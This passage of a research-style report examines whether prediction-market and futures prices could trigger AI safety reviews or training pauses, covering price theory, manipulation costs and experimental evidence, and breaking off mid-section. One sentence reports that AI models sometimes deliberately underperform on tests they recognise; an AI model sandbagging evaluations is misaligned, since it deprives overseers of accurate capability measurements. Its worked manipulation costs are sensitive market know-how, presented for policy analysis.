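# Reliability of futures and prediction-market prices as triggers for AI policy

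## What does a market price measure, and how could it trigger AI policy?

A prediction market is an exchange where people bet on future events by trading contracts. A futures market is an exchange where people agree today on the price of something they will buy or sell later. Both produce prices that anyone can see without trading, and newspapers often quote them as forecasts. A regulator or an AI developer could also use such a price to trigger a safety review or a pause in training a new model. Whether that is sensible depends first on what the price measures.

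### The contracts and the people who trade them

A prediction-market contract pays a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens, and nothing otherwise. A typical contract, Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*, pays if xAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI pauses any AI training or development for safety reasons before January 1, 2027, with The New York Times as the deciding source. At a hypothetical price of 35 cents, a buyer stakes 35 cents to gain 65 if a pause happens, and the seller stakes 65 cents to gain 35 if it doesn't. Either can get out early by trading the position to someone else.

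A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something, or to pay its cash value, on a later date at a price fixed now. Suppliers often price compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models, per GPU-hour (one hour's use of one AI chip). Suppose a startup will need 100,000 GPU-hours next June, a data-centre owner will have them to rent out, and the two agree on a futures price of $3.00 an hour. If the market price in June is $3.40, the owner pays the startup the $40,000 difference in cash, which offsets the higher rent. If the market price is $2.60, the startup pays the owner $40,000.

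US law draws the line slightly differently. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees these exchanges, explained in the Federal Register (2026) that a contract on an event can count as a futures contract or as a swap, another class of derivative. According to the same notice, exchanges listed about five new event contracts a year from 2006 to 2020, 131 in 2021, and roughly 1,600 in 2025.

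The startup and the data-centre owner are hedgers, who trade to protect themselves against changes in a price they already depend on. Speculators trade because they think the price is wrong. On today's prediction markets, a third group, people who enjoy betting, probably outnumbers both. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) covers 588 million trades by 2.48 million accounts on Polymarket, one of the two largest such exchanges. Sports accounted for 37% of the money, politics 28%, cryptocurrency 25% and technology about 1%. At Kalshi, the other large exchange, sports make up roughly 90% of volume, according to the magazine Asterisk (2026).

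Most trading on these exchanges runs through an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell. If the best offer to buy is 34 cents and the best offer to sell is 36, "the price" may mean the midpoint, 35, or the price of the last trade, which could be 34 or 36. Suppose sellers offer only 200 contracts at 36 cents, and the next offer is at 41. An order to buy 300 contracts would take all 200 at 36 cents and another 100 at 41, so spending $113 would raise the last-traded price to 41 cents. Liquidity is how much people can trade before the price moves by a given amount, and it is very low in this example.

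When few people post offers, a market can use an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and raises it by a formula after each purchase. A sponsor funds the program and accepts the risk of losing up to a known maximum. The economist Robin Hanson designed the best-known formula, the logarithmic market scoring rule.

Open interest is the number of unsettled contracts that people currently hold, while volume is the number traded over a period. If Ann buys a new contract from Bob and sells it to Carol an hour later, volume is two and open interest is one, so a market can have high volume even when people hold few contracts.

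### When 35 cents means 35%

The fair price of a contract is its expected payoff given what traders together know. For a contract that pays $1 if an event happens, that is the probability of the event, in cents. The market price can differ from the fair price, and economists have worked out fairly precisely when the two are equal.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, start from one trader with wealth *y* who believes the event has probability *q*, facing a price *π*. If the trader has logarithmic utility (each doubling of wealth is worth the same to them), the best number of contracts to buy is

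*x* = *y* (*q* − *π*) / (*π*(1 − *π*)).

A trader with $1,000 who thinks an event has a 45% chance buys about 440 contracts when the price is 35 cents. A trader with the same amount who thinks the chance is 25% sells as many. Every purchase needs a sale, so the price settles where the amounts traders want to buy and sell are equal. Because demand rises linearly with belief, that price is the mean belief. This result assumes that no trader is big enough to move the price, that richer traders do not hold systematically different views, and that nobody has money riding on the event apart from the bet. If richer traders do hold different views, the price becomes an average of beliefs weighted by wealth. The mean belief is a good estimate of the event's probability only if people's errors tend to cancel.

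Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, had raised the problem under the harsher assumption that traders care only about expected winnings, and so stake their whole budget on whichever side they think is underpriced. If "yes" contracts sell for 35 cents and "no" contracts for 65, a dollar buys more "yes" contracts, and the market balances when traders with 35% of the money think the chance is above 35% and the rest think it is below. The price gives little information about how far above or below 35% their beliefs are. At a price of *π*, the mean belief could lie anywhere between *π*² and 2*π* − *π*², or between about 12% and 58% when the price is 35 cents.

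Few people bet everything they have on every small disagreement, so Manski's range is best read as an outer limit. When Wolfers and Zitzewitz assumed more ordinary attitudes to risk and beliefs spread over ten percentage points, the price was typically within one point of the mean belief, and the gap stayed small for prices between 20 and 80 cents. The gap grew as beliefs spread out. It could therefore be larger for questions about AI, on which even experts disagree enormously, as Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh (2026) stress in *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*.

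Records of past contracts offer a more direct check. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, compared prices with outcomes over 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket, fitting the relation

logit(true frequency) = *a* + *b* · logit(price),

where the logit is the logarithm of the odds and *b* = 1 (with *a* = 0) means that prices match frequencies. For Kalshi's political contracts a week from closing, *b* was 1.83. With that slope alone, a 70-cent price corresponds to a chance of about 83%, and 35 cents to about 24%. For weather contracts in their last hour *b* was 0.69, and 35 cents corresponds to about 39%. Roughly half of the raw variation in these slopes may be noise, by Le's own estimate, so the direction deserves more trust than the exact figures. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, found something similar in Kalshi's sports contracts, whose prices matched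 frequencies well in mid-life and departed from them sharply near expiry.

Low prices matter most for AI risk, since a contract on a catastrophe would normally trade for a few cents. Polymarket's record makes it hard to tell whether such prices are too high or too low. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that purchases below 10 cents lost 6.3% when every contract counted equally and 19.3% when every dollar counted equally, though the margin of error for the second estimate includes zero. When they first grouped related contracts by event, the same purchases gained 4.1%.

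### The risk premium

Hedging, which is routine in futures markets, also moves prices away from what traders expect. Suppose everyone expects GPU-hours to rent for $3.00 in June. The data-centre owner, who has loans to repay, would rather have a certain $2.85 than an uncertain $3.00. Speculators will take on the risk only if they expect a profit, so the futures price settles at $2.85. The 15-cent difference is a risk premium, which nobody observes directly. If the startup had been the one seeking protection, the premium would have gone the other way and the price might have been $3.15. A futures price is therefore the expected later price adjusted by a premium whose size and sign depend on who most wants protection.

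The risk premium in a market price can be large. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for AI, which pay investors interest but lose them their money if a defined disaster occurs. In its illustrative figures, the expected loss is 2% a year and the interest is 10% to 14%, so someone who mistook the interest rate for the expected loss would overstate the loss by a factor of five to seven. Prediction-market contracts can carry a premium too. A company that would suffer from an AI pause might pay 40 cents for a contract with an expected payout of 35 cents, as insurance.

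A distortion is any such gap between market price and fair price, whatever its cause. Manipulation is trading or other conduct meant to create a distortion.

### What a price trigger is

A price trigger is a rule that starts an action or a review when a market price crosses a stated level. In the weakest version, the price is one input to someone's judgement. A stronger version requires a review but leaves the decision open, and the strongest starts the action automatically. The examples in the table are invented.

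| Strength | Regulator | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Input to judgement | An agency weighs the price of a contract on a major AI-enabled cyberattack alongside its own test results when it plans inspections | A safety team consults the price of a contract on a rival's release date when it schedules testing |
| Forced review | If a contract on an AI system reaching a stated level of autonomy stays above 35 cents for two weeks, the agency must hold a hearing and publish its reasons for acting or not | The same crossing obliges the company's safety board to meet before the next training run |
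| Automatic action | Licence terms suspend the largest training runs while a contract on a serious AI accident trades above 60 cents | Stricter security for model weights switches on when the futures price of a GPU-hour falls below $1, since cheap compute makes stolen weights easier to use |

Banking already uses the approach in the middle row, though with a statistic instead of a price. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) describes how the Basel III rules make the gap between credit and national income a public reference point for how much extra capital banks must hold. Supervisors have to address the number publicly, but they make the final decision. If it is wrong, they have to explain why they aren't following it. In the bottom row, a wrong number stops a training run, so people have a much stronger reason to distort it.

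### What starts AI safeguards today

Current AI policies use triggers other than market prices. Leading developers publish safety frameworks that set thresholds for individual models. If tests show that a model has a specified dangerous ability, the developer must apply specified safeguards. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, test them adversarially and report serious incidents.

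Other legal triggers are based on compute. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computational operations to train at a compute cost above $100 million. That cost test is perhaps the closest a statute has come to using a market price as a trigger. Cost is the amount of computing times its price, so a fall in chip rental prices could have put a model outside the law without making it less capable. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amended act identifies large developers by revenue instead. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

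No AI law or developer's framework appears to use a market price as its trigger, and searches found no serious proposal to do so. The closest is *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026), by the economist Abaluck. It proposes giving AI forecasting models read-only access to every leading lab's code and research notes so they can estimate the probability of specified disasters over the next one to twelve months. A high enough probability would prompt regulators to act, most naturally by imposing a pause until the forecast falls. Market prices are only one input to the forecasts, partly because each contract needs enough liquidity for its price to be informative.

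Related proposals use markets differently. AI catastrophe bonds would pay out on court rulings, measured events or industry-wide losses, and their price would serve as an incentive and a signal. Hanson's futarchy goes further than any price trigger for AI, because voters would choose the goals and markets would determine which policies best reach them. The Tony Blair Institute notes that futarchy has not gained widespread use in two decades.

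### The case for using prices

The general case for relying on market prices rests on Friedrich Hayek's argument that knowledge is scattered among many people and prices combine it. *Statement on Prediction Markets* (Litan, Zitzewitz and colleagues, 2007) is the most prominent endorsement of this case. Its signatories, including the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Daniel Kahneman, argued that prediction markets could substantially improve public and private decisions, and asked US regulators to allow small-stakes ones. *Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004) makes the boldest theoretical claim, that in a truly efficient market no poll or other available information can improve on the price, even if many of the traders are irrational. Manski replied that efficiency is a hypothesis that may hold in some settings. That seems right, and it means efficiency has to be shown for each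 market.

Market prices are attractive as triggers for AI policy partly because the existing triggers can fail. Mehta points out that models sometimes deliberately underperform on tests they recognise, and a dangerous ability may exist before anyone measures it. A price reflects traders' expectations about the future and updates throughout the day. In June 2025, according to Asterisk, prediction markets put the chance of US strikes on Iran that week at 58% when the bombers were already on their way, while many Middle East experts dismissed the prospect. Prices are also costly to fake because other traders can profit at the expense of anyone who pushes a price away from the truth, whereas an expert pays nothing for a careless or self-serving survey answer.

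A forum post, *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?*, adds that markets could draw out what insiders at AI labs know. But the Solflare contract on AI pauses forbids trading by anyone with material non-public information about the event, which formally excludes the people best placed to inform its price.

The people who hold the dispersed knowledge also have to trade on it. From 2021, Kalshi ran weekly contracts on COVID-19 numbers, the kind of public-interest question the academics had in mind, and trading averaged $8,000 per contract. A contract on German cases was priced at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit, and it then paid out.

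### Where a price trigger can fail

One rule in the table suspends the largest training runs while a contract on a serious AI accident trades above 60 cents. Someone can move that price deliberately. A developer in the middle of an expensive run has an outside stake, which is a gain from the price itself or from the decision it triggers, apart from the contract's payoff. Selling enough contracts to hold the price at 59 cents might cost the developer less than a suspension would, and a rival might buy contracts to trigger one. The obstacle to both is the counter-trader, who trades against a distortion for profit and needs both money and confidence to do it.

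A price can also fail to measure what policy needs even when nobody interferes with it. The contract on AI pauses pays out if The New York Times confirms a pause, so its price depends on company decisions and how they become public, and only loosely on danger. Risk premiums and the unreliable pricing of unlikely outcomes contribute to the same problem.

The last failure comes from the rule itself. If traders expect the suspension to prevent accidents, they will not pay 60 cents for a contract on an accident. The price then stays low because they expect the regulator to step in, so a regulator who takes the low price as a reason not to act has misread it.

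These failures need different remedies. More liquidity makes the price harder to manipulate, but it doesn't fix a badly chosen question or a price that already reflects the policy's effect. The Federal Register notice restates the duty of US exchanges to list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation, which doesn't address the other two failures.

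## How can one trader move a price away from the expected outcome?

In a futures market, a large trader can sometimes interfere with the price at which contracts settle. But ordinary buying and selling can often distort the price, even when the trader does not intend it.

### Why an order moves the price

Buying a contract usually raises its price, even if the buyer knows nothing about the event. The standard explanation is the model in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985), which has three kinds of trader. An insider knows what the contract is worth. Noise traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to its worth, such as needing cash or enjoying betting. Market makers take the other side of every order, and competition among them drives their expected profit to zero. Market makers see the net order flow, which is how many more contracts people want to buy than to sell, but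 not who placed each order.

A burst of buying might come from the insider, so market makers respond by raising the price. In the one-round version of the model, which *Liquidity Premium and Investment Horizons* (2026) restates, the price is

*p* = *p*₀ + *λy*,

where *p*₀ is the price before trading, *y* is the net order flow, and *λ* (lambda) is how far each contract moves the price. Solving the model gives

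*λ* = *S* / (2*N*).

*S* is the standard deviation of the contract's worth given public information, so it measures how much the insider might know that others don't. *N* is the standard deviation of the noise traders' net orders. A price is easy to move when an insider could know a lot and few other people are trading.

Take a contract on an AI pause that trades at 35 cents. Suppose *S* is 10 cents and *N* is 5,000 contracts. Then *λ* is 0.001 cents, and net buying of 10,000 contracts raises the price by 10 cents. If *N* is only 500, it takes 1,000 contracts. (Kyle's model uses normal distributions, which fit a contract worth between nothing and $1 only roughly.)

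The insider buys too little to push the price up to the contract's full value, because a larger order raises the price of every contract in it. If the contract is worth 45 cents, the insider buys 5,000 contracts and the price rises to 40 cents on average. Kyle also solved a version with continuous trading, in which the insider buys gradually and the price reflects all the private information by the end.

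Noise trading hides a manipulator as well as it hides an insider. If someone who knows nothing buys 10,000 contracts, the price still rises by 10 cents. Market makers raise the price because a rise of that size is the right response on average to such a burst of buying, even though this one contains no information.

On real exchanges, moving a price can take little money. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared price changes with net dollars of buying for 11,898 Polymarket contracts, excluding the periods around sudden large moves. Buying had a measurable upward effect in 43% of them. Among those contracts, a five-point rise went with a median of $21,773 in net buying. The median was $110,183 for sports contracts and $8,144 for technology contracts.

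Those figures might understate the cost of moving a price without news, because news can cause buying and a price rise at the same time. But a manipulator who spends $8,144 may lose less than that, because the contracts still have some value and can be sold later. Estimates of *λ* also depend on the method. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) reports mostly negative values over 2022–2026, as if buying lowered prices, and attributes this to how market makers trade as contracts approach settlement.

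Kyle's formula implies that *λ* should be higher where one person might know the answer, and Kalshi's trading records are consistent with this. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) used 41.6 million trades to compare contracts about a single company or person with contracts on broad quantities such as inflation or the stock market. Trades moved prices significantly more on the single-name contracts, and the effect was almost entirely permanent. One such contract was on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the 2026 Super Bowl, which he didn't. After his stepson mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event, fraternity brothers bet on "no", and the "yes" price fell from about 70 cents to 30.

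Employees of an AI lab may know whether it will pause training. Market makers trading a contract on that question therefore have good reason to treat a large order as a possible sign of inside knowledge, and a manipulator can exploit their caution to move the price.

### What a push costs under Hanson's scoring rule

An automated market maker doesn't draw inferences from orders. It follows a formula, so anyone can work out exactly what a push would cost. Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule, in the notation of *Who Aggregates Information?* (2026) slightly simplified, keeps a running total

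*C* = *b* ln(e^(*Y*/*b*) + e^(*N*/*b*)),

where *Y* and *N* are now the numbers of "yes" and "no" contracts sold so far and *b* is a liquidity setting that the sponsor chooses. A buyer pays the amount by which the purchase increases *C*. The price of a "yes" contract is e^(*Y*/*b*) divided by the sum in the brackets, so one minus the price is e^(*N*/*b*) divided by the same sum. Buying "yes" leaves *N* unchanged. Moving the price from *p* to *p*′ therefore costs

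*b* ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*′)).

With *b* = $10,000, raising the price from 30 to 50 cents costs 10,000 × ln(0.7/0.5), or about $3,365, and buys 8,473 contracts. If the fair price is 30 cents, those contracts are worth $2,542 on average, so the manipulator's expected loss is about $823. In general the expected loss is

*b* [*p* ln(*p*/*p*′) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*′))].

The part in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, by Chen, Gao and colleagues, uses the same expression for what a trader loses by reporting a false probability.

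The table shows how much some other price moves would cost a manipulator if *b* = $10,000, the price starts at the fair price, and nobody trades against the manipulator.

| Push | Contracts bought | Outlay | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 cents | 7,472 | $541 | $167 |
| 30 to 35 cents | 2,283 | $741 | $56 |
| 30 to 50 cents | 8,473 | $3,365 | $823 |
| 30 to 70 cents | 16,946 | $8,473 | $3,389 |

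Small price moves are very cheap, which helps a manipulator who only needs to push a price slightly to cross a trigger. Moving a price from 30 to 50 cents is four times as far as moving it from 30 to 35, but the expected loss is about fifteen times as large. Low prices also take little money to move. *ParlayMarket* (2026) derives a local price impact of *p*(1 − *p*)/*b* per contract, so moving a price near zero takes more contracts, but each one costs only a few cents. Someone could double the apparent chance of a catastrophe, from 5% to 10%, for an expected loss of $167.

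A temporary push can cost even less. The running total depends only on how many contracts people hold, so a manipulator who buys until the price rises from 30 to 50 cents and then sells everything gets the full $3,365 back, apart from fees, if nobody else trades in between. The $823 is the expected loss from holding the contracts until they settle.

The manipulator's expected loss of $823 is also the expected profit of a counter-trader who pushes the price back to 30 cents by buying the same number of "no" contracts for $5,108. To distort the price again, the manipulator would have to take the same expected loss a second time.

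A sponsor can make it more expensive to push the price by raising *b*. Raising *b* from $10,000 to $100,000 makes every dollar figure in the table ten times as large, but it does the same to the sponsor's maximum loss. For a market that opens at 50 cents, that loss is *b* ln 2, so it rises from about $6,900 to about $69,000.

Kalshi and Polymarket use order books, so these figures are only a guide to what moving a price would cost there. The supply of offers in an order book depends on market makers who want to profit, and it changes with conditions (*Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets*, 2026). Moving the price might cost far more than the formula implies, or almost nothing.

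### When one trader has most of the money

A price can also end up far from the fair price without anyone trying to put it there. The wealth-weighted average of beliefs in Wolfers and Zitzewitz's model shows how. Suppose 100 traders have $1,000 each and think an event has a 20% chance, while one trader has $400,000 and thinks the chance is 60%. The price is

(100 × $1,000 × 0.20 + $400,000 × 0.60) / $500,000 = $0.52.

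If every person counted equally, it would be just over 20 cents.

The 100 small traders think the contract is worth 20 cents, so they sell it at 52. Each risks about $615, well over half of what they have. The rich trader takes the other side of all their bets with about $67,000, a sixth of the fortune. The small traders don't sell more because they aren't willing to risk any more of their money.

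This calculation ignores the fact that buying raises the price, which a rich trader would surely notice. A trader who allows for that does best to stop at 36 cents, after staking about $25,000, because continuing to 52 cents would mean paying more for every contract. So an honest investor with a strong opinion has a reason to hold back, much like Kyle's insider, but someone who wants a high price for its own sake may not.

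Manski's assumption that traders care only about expected winnings gives the rich trader even more influence over the price. The other 100 can stake only $100,000 between them, and the rich trader will accept all of those bets at any price below 60 cents, so the price settles at 60, the rich trader's own estimate. Wolfers and Zitzewitz called Manski's model a worst case and checked it against data, including 1.4 million probability forecasts from an American football contest. Market prices fitted those forecasts better under the assumption that traders dislike risk. This is a good reply for markets with many traders of similar size, but with one trader this rich, either model can give a price far from what nearly everyone believes.

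Whether 52 cents is a distortion depends on what the rich trader knows. Wolfers and Zitzewitz suggest that weighting by wealth may improve a forecast, because people who judge well tend to get richer. Siemroth adds that people with more money at stake have more reason to pay for information, regardless of their past success. Both arguments are plausible for a trader who made a fortune on the same exchange, but weaker for one who made their money elsewhere and is acting on a hunch about AI.

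A risk premium can also distort the price, even when everyone agrees about the odds. In a variant of the example, all 101 traders think an AI pause has a 20% chance, but the rich trader owns a start-up and would have only $200,000 left if a pause happened. If all the traders have logarithmic utility and take the price as given, the price settles at about 29 cents. The owner buys roughly 45,000 contracts as a hedge and knowingly pays about $4,300 more than their expected payout.

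Enthusiasm can also move a price away from the expected outcome. In Wolfers and Zitzewitz's example, people who like betting on the Red Sox raise the price unless enough profit-seekers bet against them. Bartlett and O'Hara found that Kalshi traders overpaid for "yes" in single-name contracts across the whole range of prices. Market makers earned 1.91 cents per contract on these, compared with 0.82 cents on broad-based contracts. The overpricing persists even though more than 2,000 small market makers compete for such profits on Kalshi.

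### Why a manipulator might make the price more accurate

Anyone who recognises that a price is distorted can profit by trading against it. *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) studies the consequences by adding a manipulator to a version of Kyle's model. The manipulator wants the price close to a target, and the manipulator's dissatisfaction is proportional to the square of the gap between the two. The other traders don't know the target.

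One of their results is that the average target has no effect on prices. Suppose everyone expects an AI developer to sell about 10,000 contracts on a serious accident, to make accidents look unlikely. Market makers then don't lower the price in response to net selling of 10,000. Only differences from the expected amount move the price, so with the *λ* from the earlier example, selling 15,000 contracts would lower it by 5 cents instead of 15.

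Greater uncertainty about a manipulator's target can make prices more accurate on average. A manipulator's orders are unrelated to what the contract is worth, so they add to the noise. More noise means a lower *λ*, which lets informed traders buy more before the price moves against them. In Kyle's model, an insider's expected profit is (*v* − *p*₀)²/(4*λ*), where *v* is what the contract is worth. An insider who knows that the price is 10 cents too low expects to make $250 with the earlier *λ*, and $500 if the noise doubles. With more profit available, more people will find it worthwhile to research the contract's value.

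The improvement depends on those newcomers. With a single insider, more noise doesn't change accuracy, because the insider trades more in response and half of the original uncertainty still remains.

Hanson put the case more boldly in a blog post, *Rah Price Manipulators*, arguing that rich manipulators with legislative agendas would be good for markets on climate change. He accepts that a manipulator who buys raises the price if everyone else's behaviour stays the same. But he argues that the possibility of manipulation makes prices more accurate when averaged over everything a manipulator might want and traders might know, because it encourages other people to trade and do research. Better average accuracy would mean fewer false alarms over a large number of contracts. However, a price trigger will often depend on one contract, and average accuracy is little help in judging whether someone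 has pushed that contract's price.

The argument also holds only if counter-traders have enough money. Traders in the model don't mind risk and have unlimited budgets, unlike the 100 people with $1,000 each. Real markets fall between these two cases, and Kalshi may be closer to the 100 people than one would expect. Bartlett and O'Hara report that large stock-market trading firms such as Citadel Securities stayed off Kalshi during the period studied, partly because the firms could not hedge the positions. Big institutions accounted for only about 5% of matched bids. Laboratory results on manipulation are mixed, but Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) found that well-funded, single-minded manipulators could mislead people who relied on the price.

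The time to settlement also affects whether trading against a manipulator is worthwhile. The counter-trader in the scoring-rule example put up $5,108 for an expected profit of $823, a return of 16%. That is an excellent return if the contract settles next month, but only about 5% a year, with a 30% chance of losing the whole stake, if it settles in three years. Polymarket pays interest on some long-dated contracts (3.25% a year in July 2026), which makes waiting less costly, but a manipulator who holds eligible contracts earns this interest too.

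Above all, counter-traders have to recognise a manipulator. *Deep-pocketed Manipulators Are a Prediction Market’s Friend*, a blog post that supports Hanson and Oprea's conclusion, concedes that it is hard to distinguish a manipulator from a rich trader who has a different estimate. Anyone who saw the Bezos contract fall to 30 cents, assumed manipulation and bought "yes" would have lost their whole stake. More generally, Bartlett and O'Hara found that when trading in Kalshi's single-name contracts was very one-sided, its direction helped predict the outcome. They found no such relation in broad-based contracts. Betting against a sudden rush of orders is therefore riskier on a question about one AI company than on a stock index, and sensible traders may not do it even when the orders come from a manipulator.

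### When a trader gains from the price itself

Hanson and Oprea assume a manipulator who prefers some prices to others. Chen and colleagues examine where such a preference might come from and what other traders can infer from it. In their main example, a health agency runs a market on the coming flu season and orders vaccines according to the final price. A vaccine company has private information about the flu and a stake outside the market, because a higher final price means more orders. The company trades once, and then another trader responds.

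Suppose, using the figures in the table above, that the company's information implies either a 30% or a 50% chance of widespread flu, and the market uses the scoring rule with *b* = $10,000. If the second trader believed whatever the company's trade implied, a company whose information implied 30% could push the price to 50 cents for an expected loss of $823, and would do so whenever extra vaccine orders were worth more than that. The second trader knows this, so won't assume that a price of 50 cents means the company's information implies a 50% chance.

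If being believed is worth $3,389 to the company, then with weak information it would be willing to push the price as far as 70 cents, where its expected loss is $3,389, but no further. A company with strong information can therefore prove that its information is strong by pushing the price to 70 cents. Its expected loss is only about $872, because it thinks the contracts are worth 50 cents each. The second trader concludes that the company's information is strong and moves the price to the level that both traders' information supports.

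Chen and colleagues compare this with Michael Spence's theory of education, in which able workers take a degree partly because less able ones would find it too hard to copy them. So a large outside stake need not distort the final price, provided everyone knows about it. But the price still passes through 70 cents on the way, so a trigger that reacted immediately would go off at the wrong price.

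This outcome isn't guaranteed even when the stake is public. In other equilibria of the same game, the company sometimes makes the same trade whatever it knows, and the price never reflects some information. Chen and colleagues give reasons to think the informative equilibria are more natural, but they don't claim to know which equilibrium real traders would reach.

If the second trader isn't sure whether the company has a stake, and the stake is large enough, the price can't fully reveal what the company knows. A company with strong information and no stake has no reason to exaggerate, so it moves the price to 50 cents. A company with weak information and a stake can also move it to 50 cents, so the second trader can't tell which company it is and has to settle on a price between those that the weak and strong information would justify. This uncertainty is the more realistic case on an exchange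 with pseudonymous accounts, such as Polymarket.

Hanson and Oprea found that uncertainty about a manipulator can help, while Chen and colleagues found that it does harm. I don't think the findings differ mainly because of a disagreement about manipulators.

The models differ in who can obtain the information. In Hanson and Oprea's model, other traders can do their own research, so the prospect of betting against a manipulator brings more information into the market. In the flu example, only the company has the information, and nobody else can obtain it, however much they would profit. Many questions about AI depend on information such as unpublished test results, so they are closer to the flu example.

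### A large trader in a simulated market

Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, used a simulation to test the effect of wealth. Their simulated election market had 100 well-informed traders, who each received a slightly inaccurate reading of public opinion in every period. They then added one large trader who always valued the contract at 60 cents, about 10 cents too high, and varied that trader's share of the market's total money.

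The large trader needed about 40% of the money to cause a meaningful error. Smart and colleagues also derived a formula for the point at which the price stops moving:

price error = large trader's share of the money × large trader's error.

Because the price is a wealth-weighted average of traders' estimates, a trader with 40% of the money and an error of 10 cents moves the price 4 cents away from the expected outcome. In the earlier example, the rich trader had 80% of the money and differed from everyone else by 40 cents, which raised the price by 32 cents, from 20 to 52.

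In the formula, the distortion lasts as long as the large trader keeps the same opinion and share of the money, although Smart and colleagues describe such distortions as temporary. In practice, the trader may lose some of that share to better-informed people, who earned more in the simulations when a large trader was present.

How fast a price recovers from a shock depends on the other traders. Some may learn slowly, giving more weight to their old opinion than to new information. Others may herd, treating the market price itself as evidence. A distorted price can then change their opinions, and their trades can help keep it distorted. In the simulations with a large trader who had 30% of the money, small and moderate amounts of herding made little difference, but when traders looked only at the price, it recovered more slowly and swung back and forth.

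The simulation could overstate or understate how far one trader can move a price. It fixes the number of other traders, so it excludes the effect Hanson and Oprea rely on, in which new traders arrive to profit from the distortion. But it also gives the large trader no outside stake, and it assumes that every other trader keeps receiving independent information about the truth, which is optimistic for a question about a secretive AI lab.

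The 40% figure depends on the simulation's settings. It is a share of all traders' money, so it can be a small sum in a small market. If the other traders have $12,000 between them, one trader needs $8,000 to reach 40%, which equals the amount traded on the average Kalshi contract about COVID-19.

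## How long have such distortions lasted in experiments and real markets?

People have deliberately pushed market prices many times, and the effects have lasted from a few minutes to at least two months. The cleanest measurements come from researchers who placed bets at random. They knew their trades contained no information, so any effect that remained in the price was a distortion. In real markets, only the trader knows the motive, and nobody can observe what the price would have been without the trade.

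### Bets placed at random

The economist Colin Camerer ran an early test at the racetrack. Tracks use pari-mutuel betting, in which people who backed the winner share the pool of money bet on the race, so a horse's odds depend on how much money is on it. In *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?* (Camerer, 1998), he bet $500 or $1,000 on a horse, cancelled the bet before the race, and compared the horse with another that had started at similar odds. The bets visibly moved the odds. According to *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025), he cancelled the bets after about 12 minutes, and the effect vanished within about 20.

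Cancelling a bet takes its money out of the pool, so the odds would have gone back even if nobody had reacted, yet economists often count Camerer's experiment as a failed manipulation. Camerer tested whether other people would follow a large bet. On balance they didn't, though he changed his mind about why. In the working paper, Camerer (1996) concluded that bettors had not mistaken his bets for information. By 1998 he thought that some had and others hadn't, and that their reactions roughly offset each other. If more bettors had mistaken his bets for information, the odds would have stayed distorted after he cancelled them.

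*Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2006) describes 11 trades that one of the two economists made on the 2000 US presidential election at the Iowa Electronic Market, a small exchange run by the University of Iowa. He left the trades in place, so other people had to correct them. The trades were about ten days apart, and a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index decided which party each one favoured. He traded late in the evening, when few people were watching and nobody could easily check for news. The trades totalled $3,116, about 2% of all the money traded in the market.

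The Iowa Electronic Markets had two linked contracts, one on which party would win the most votes and one on each party's share of the vote. Four of the trades were in the winner contract only, three were in the vote-share contract only, and four were in both. A typical trade in the winner contract was worth 28% of a normal day's volume, and the price had moved by about 2.5 cents half an hour later.

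Averaged over all 11 trades, the price rose by 4% of its level in the first half-hour. Half of that rise was gone within two hours and the rest within twelve. When the trade was in only one contract, the price of the other barely moved, which suggests that people did not treat the trade as news. When it was in both, as an insider's trade would be, the effect lasted about a day. The effects of trades in the second half of the campaign also lasted about a day, although the market was bigger by then. Rhode and Strumpf suspect that people who joined late had less experience and were easier to fool.

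The Iowa Electronic Markets let each person invest no more than $500, and PredictIt, a later US exchange for political bets, had a cap of $850. Much of the older evidence on these markets therefore comes from exchanges where nobody could trade on a large scale. A cap limits both manipulators and the people who trade against them. Rhode and Strumpf point out that, with the cap, Iowa's traders had little reason to fear that one rich speculator would keep buying and hold the price up. Without a cap, that fear could stop people from trading against a distortion even when they recognise it.

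The same market produced a far larger distortion without a manipulator. The winner contract paid out on the popular vote, which Al Gore won. When television networks called the Electoral College for George W. Bush in the early morning, the price of the Bush contract rose to nearly a dollar, although Bush was already likely to lose the popular vote. Traders had apparently misread the contract. For several hours, anyone who had read the rules could have bought Gore contracts for a few cents and made a nearly certain profit. The price was right again the next day.

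### A push that was still visible after 60 days

The economists Rasooly and Rozzi ran a much larger experiment on Manifold, an exchange where people traded mainly in a play currency. Users could convert their winnings into donations to charity, at 100 units to the dollar. Between December 2023 and April 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They bought enough "yes" contracts to raise the price by five points in the first group and enough "no" contracts to lower it by five points in the second, and they left the third alone. An average of 27 people had already traded in each market. Many of the questions were about AI and how fast it would develop.

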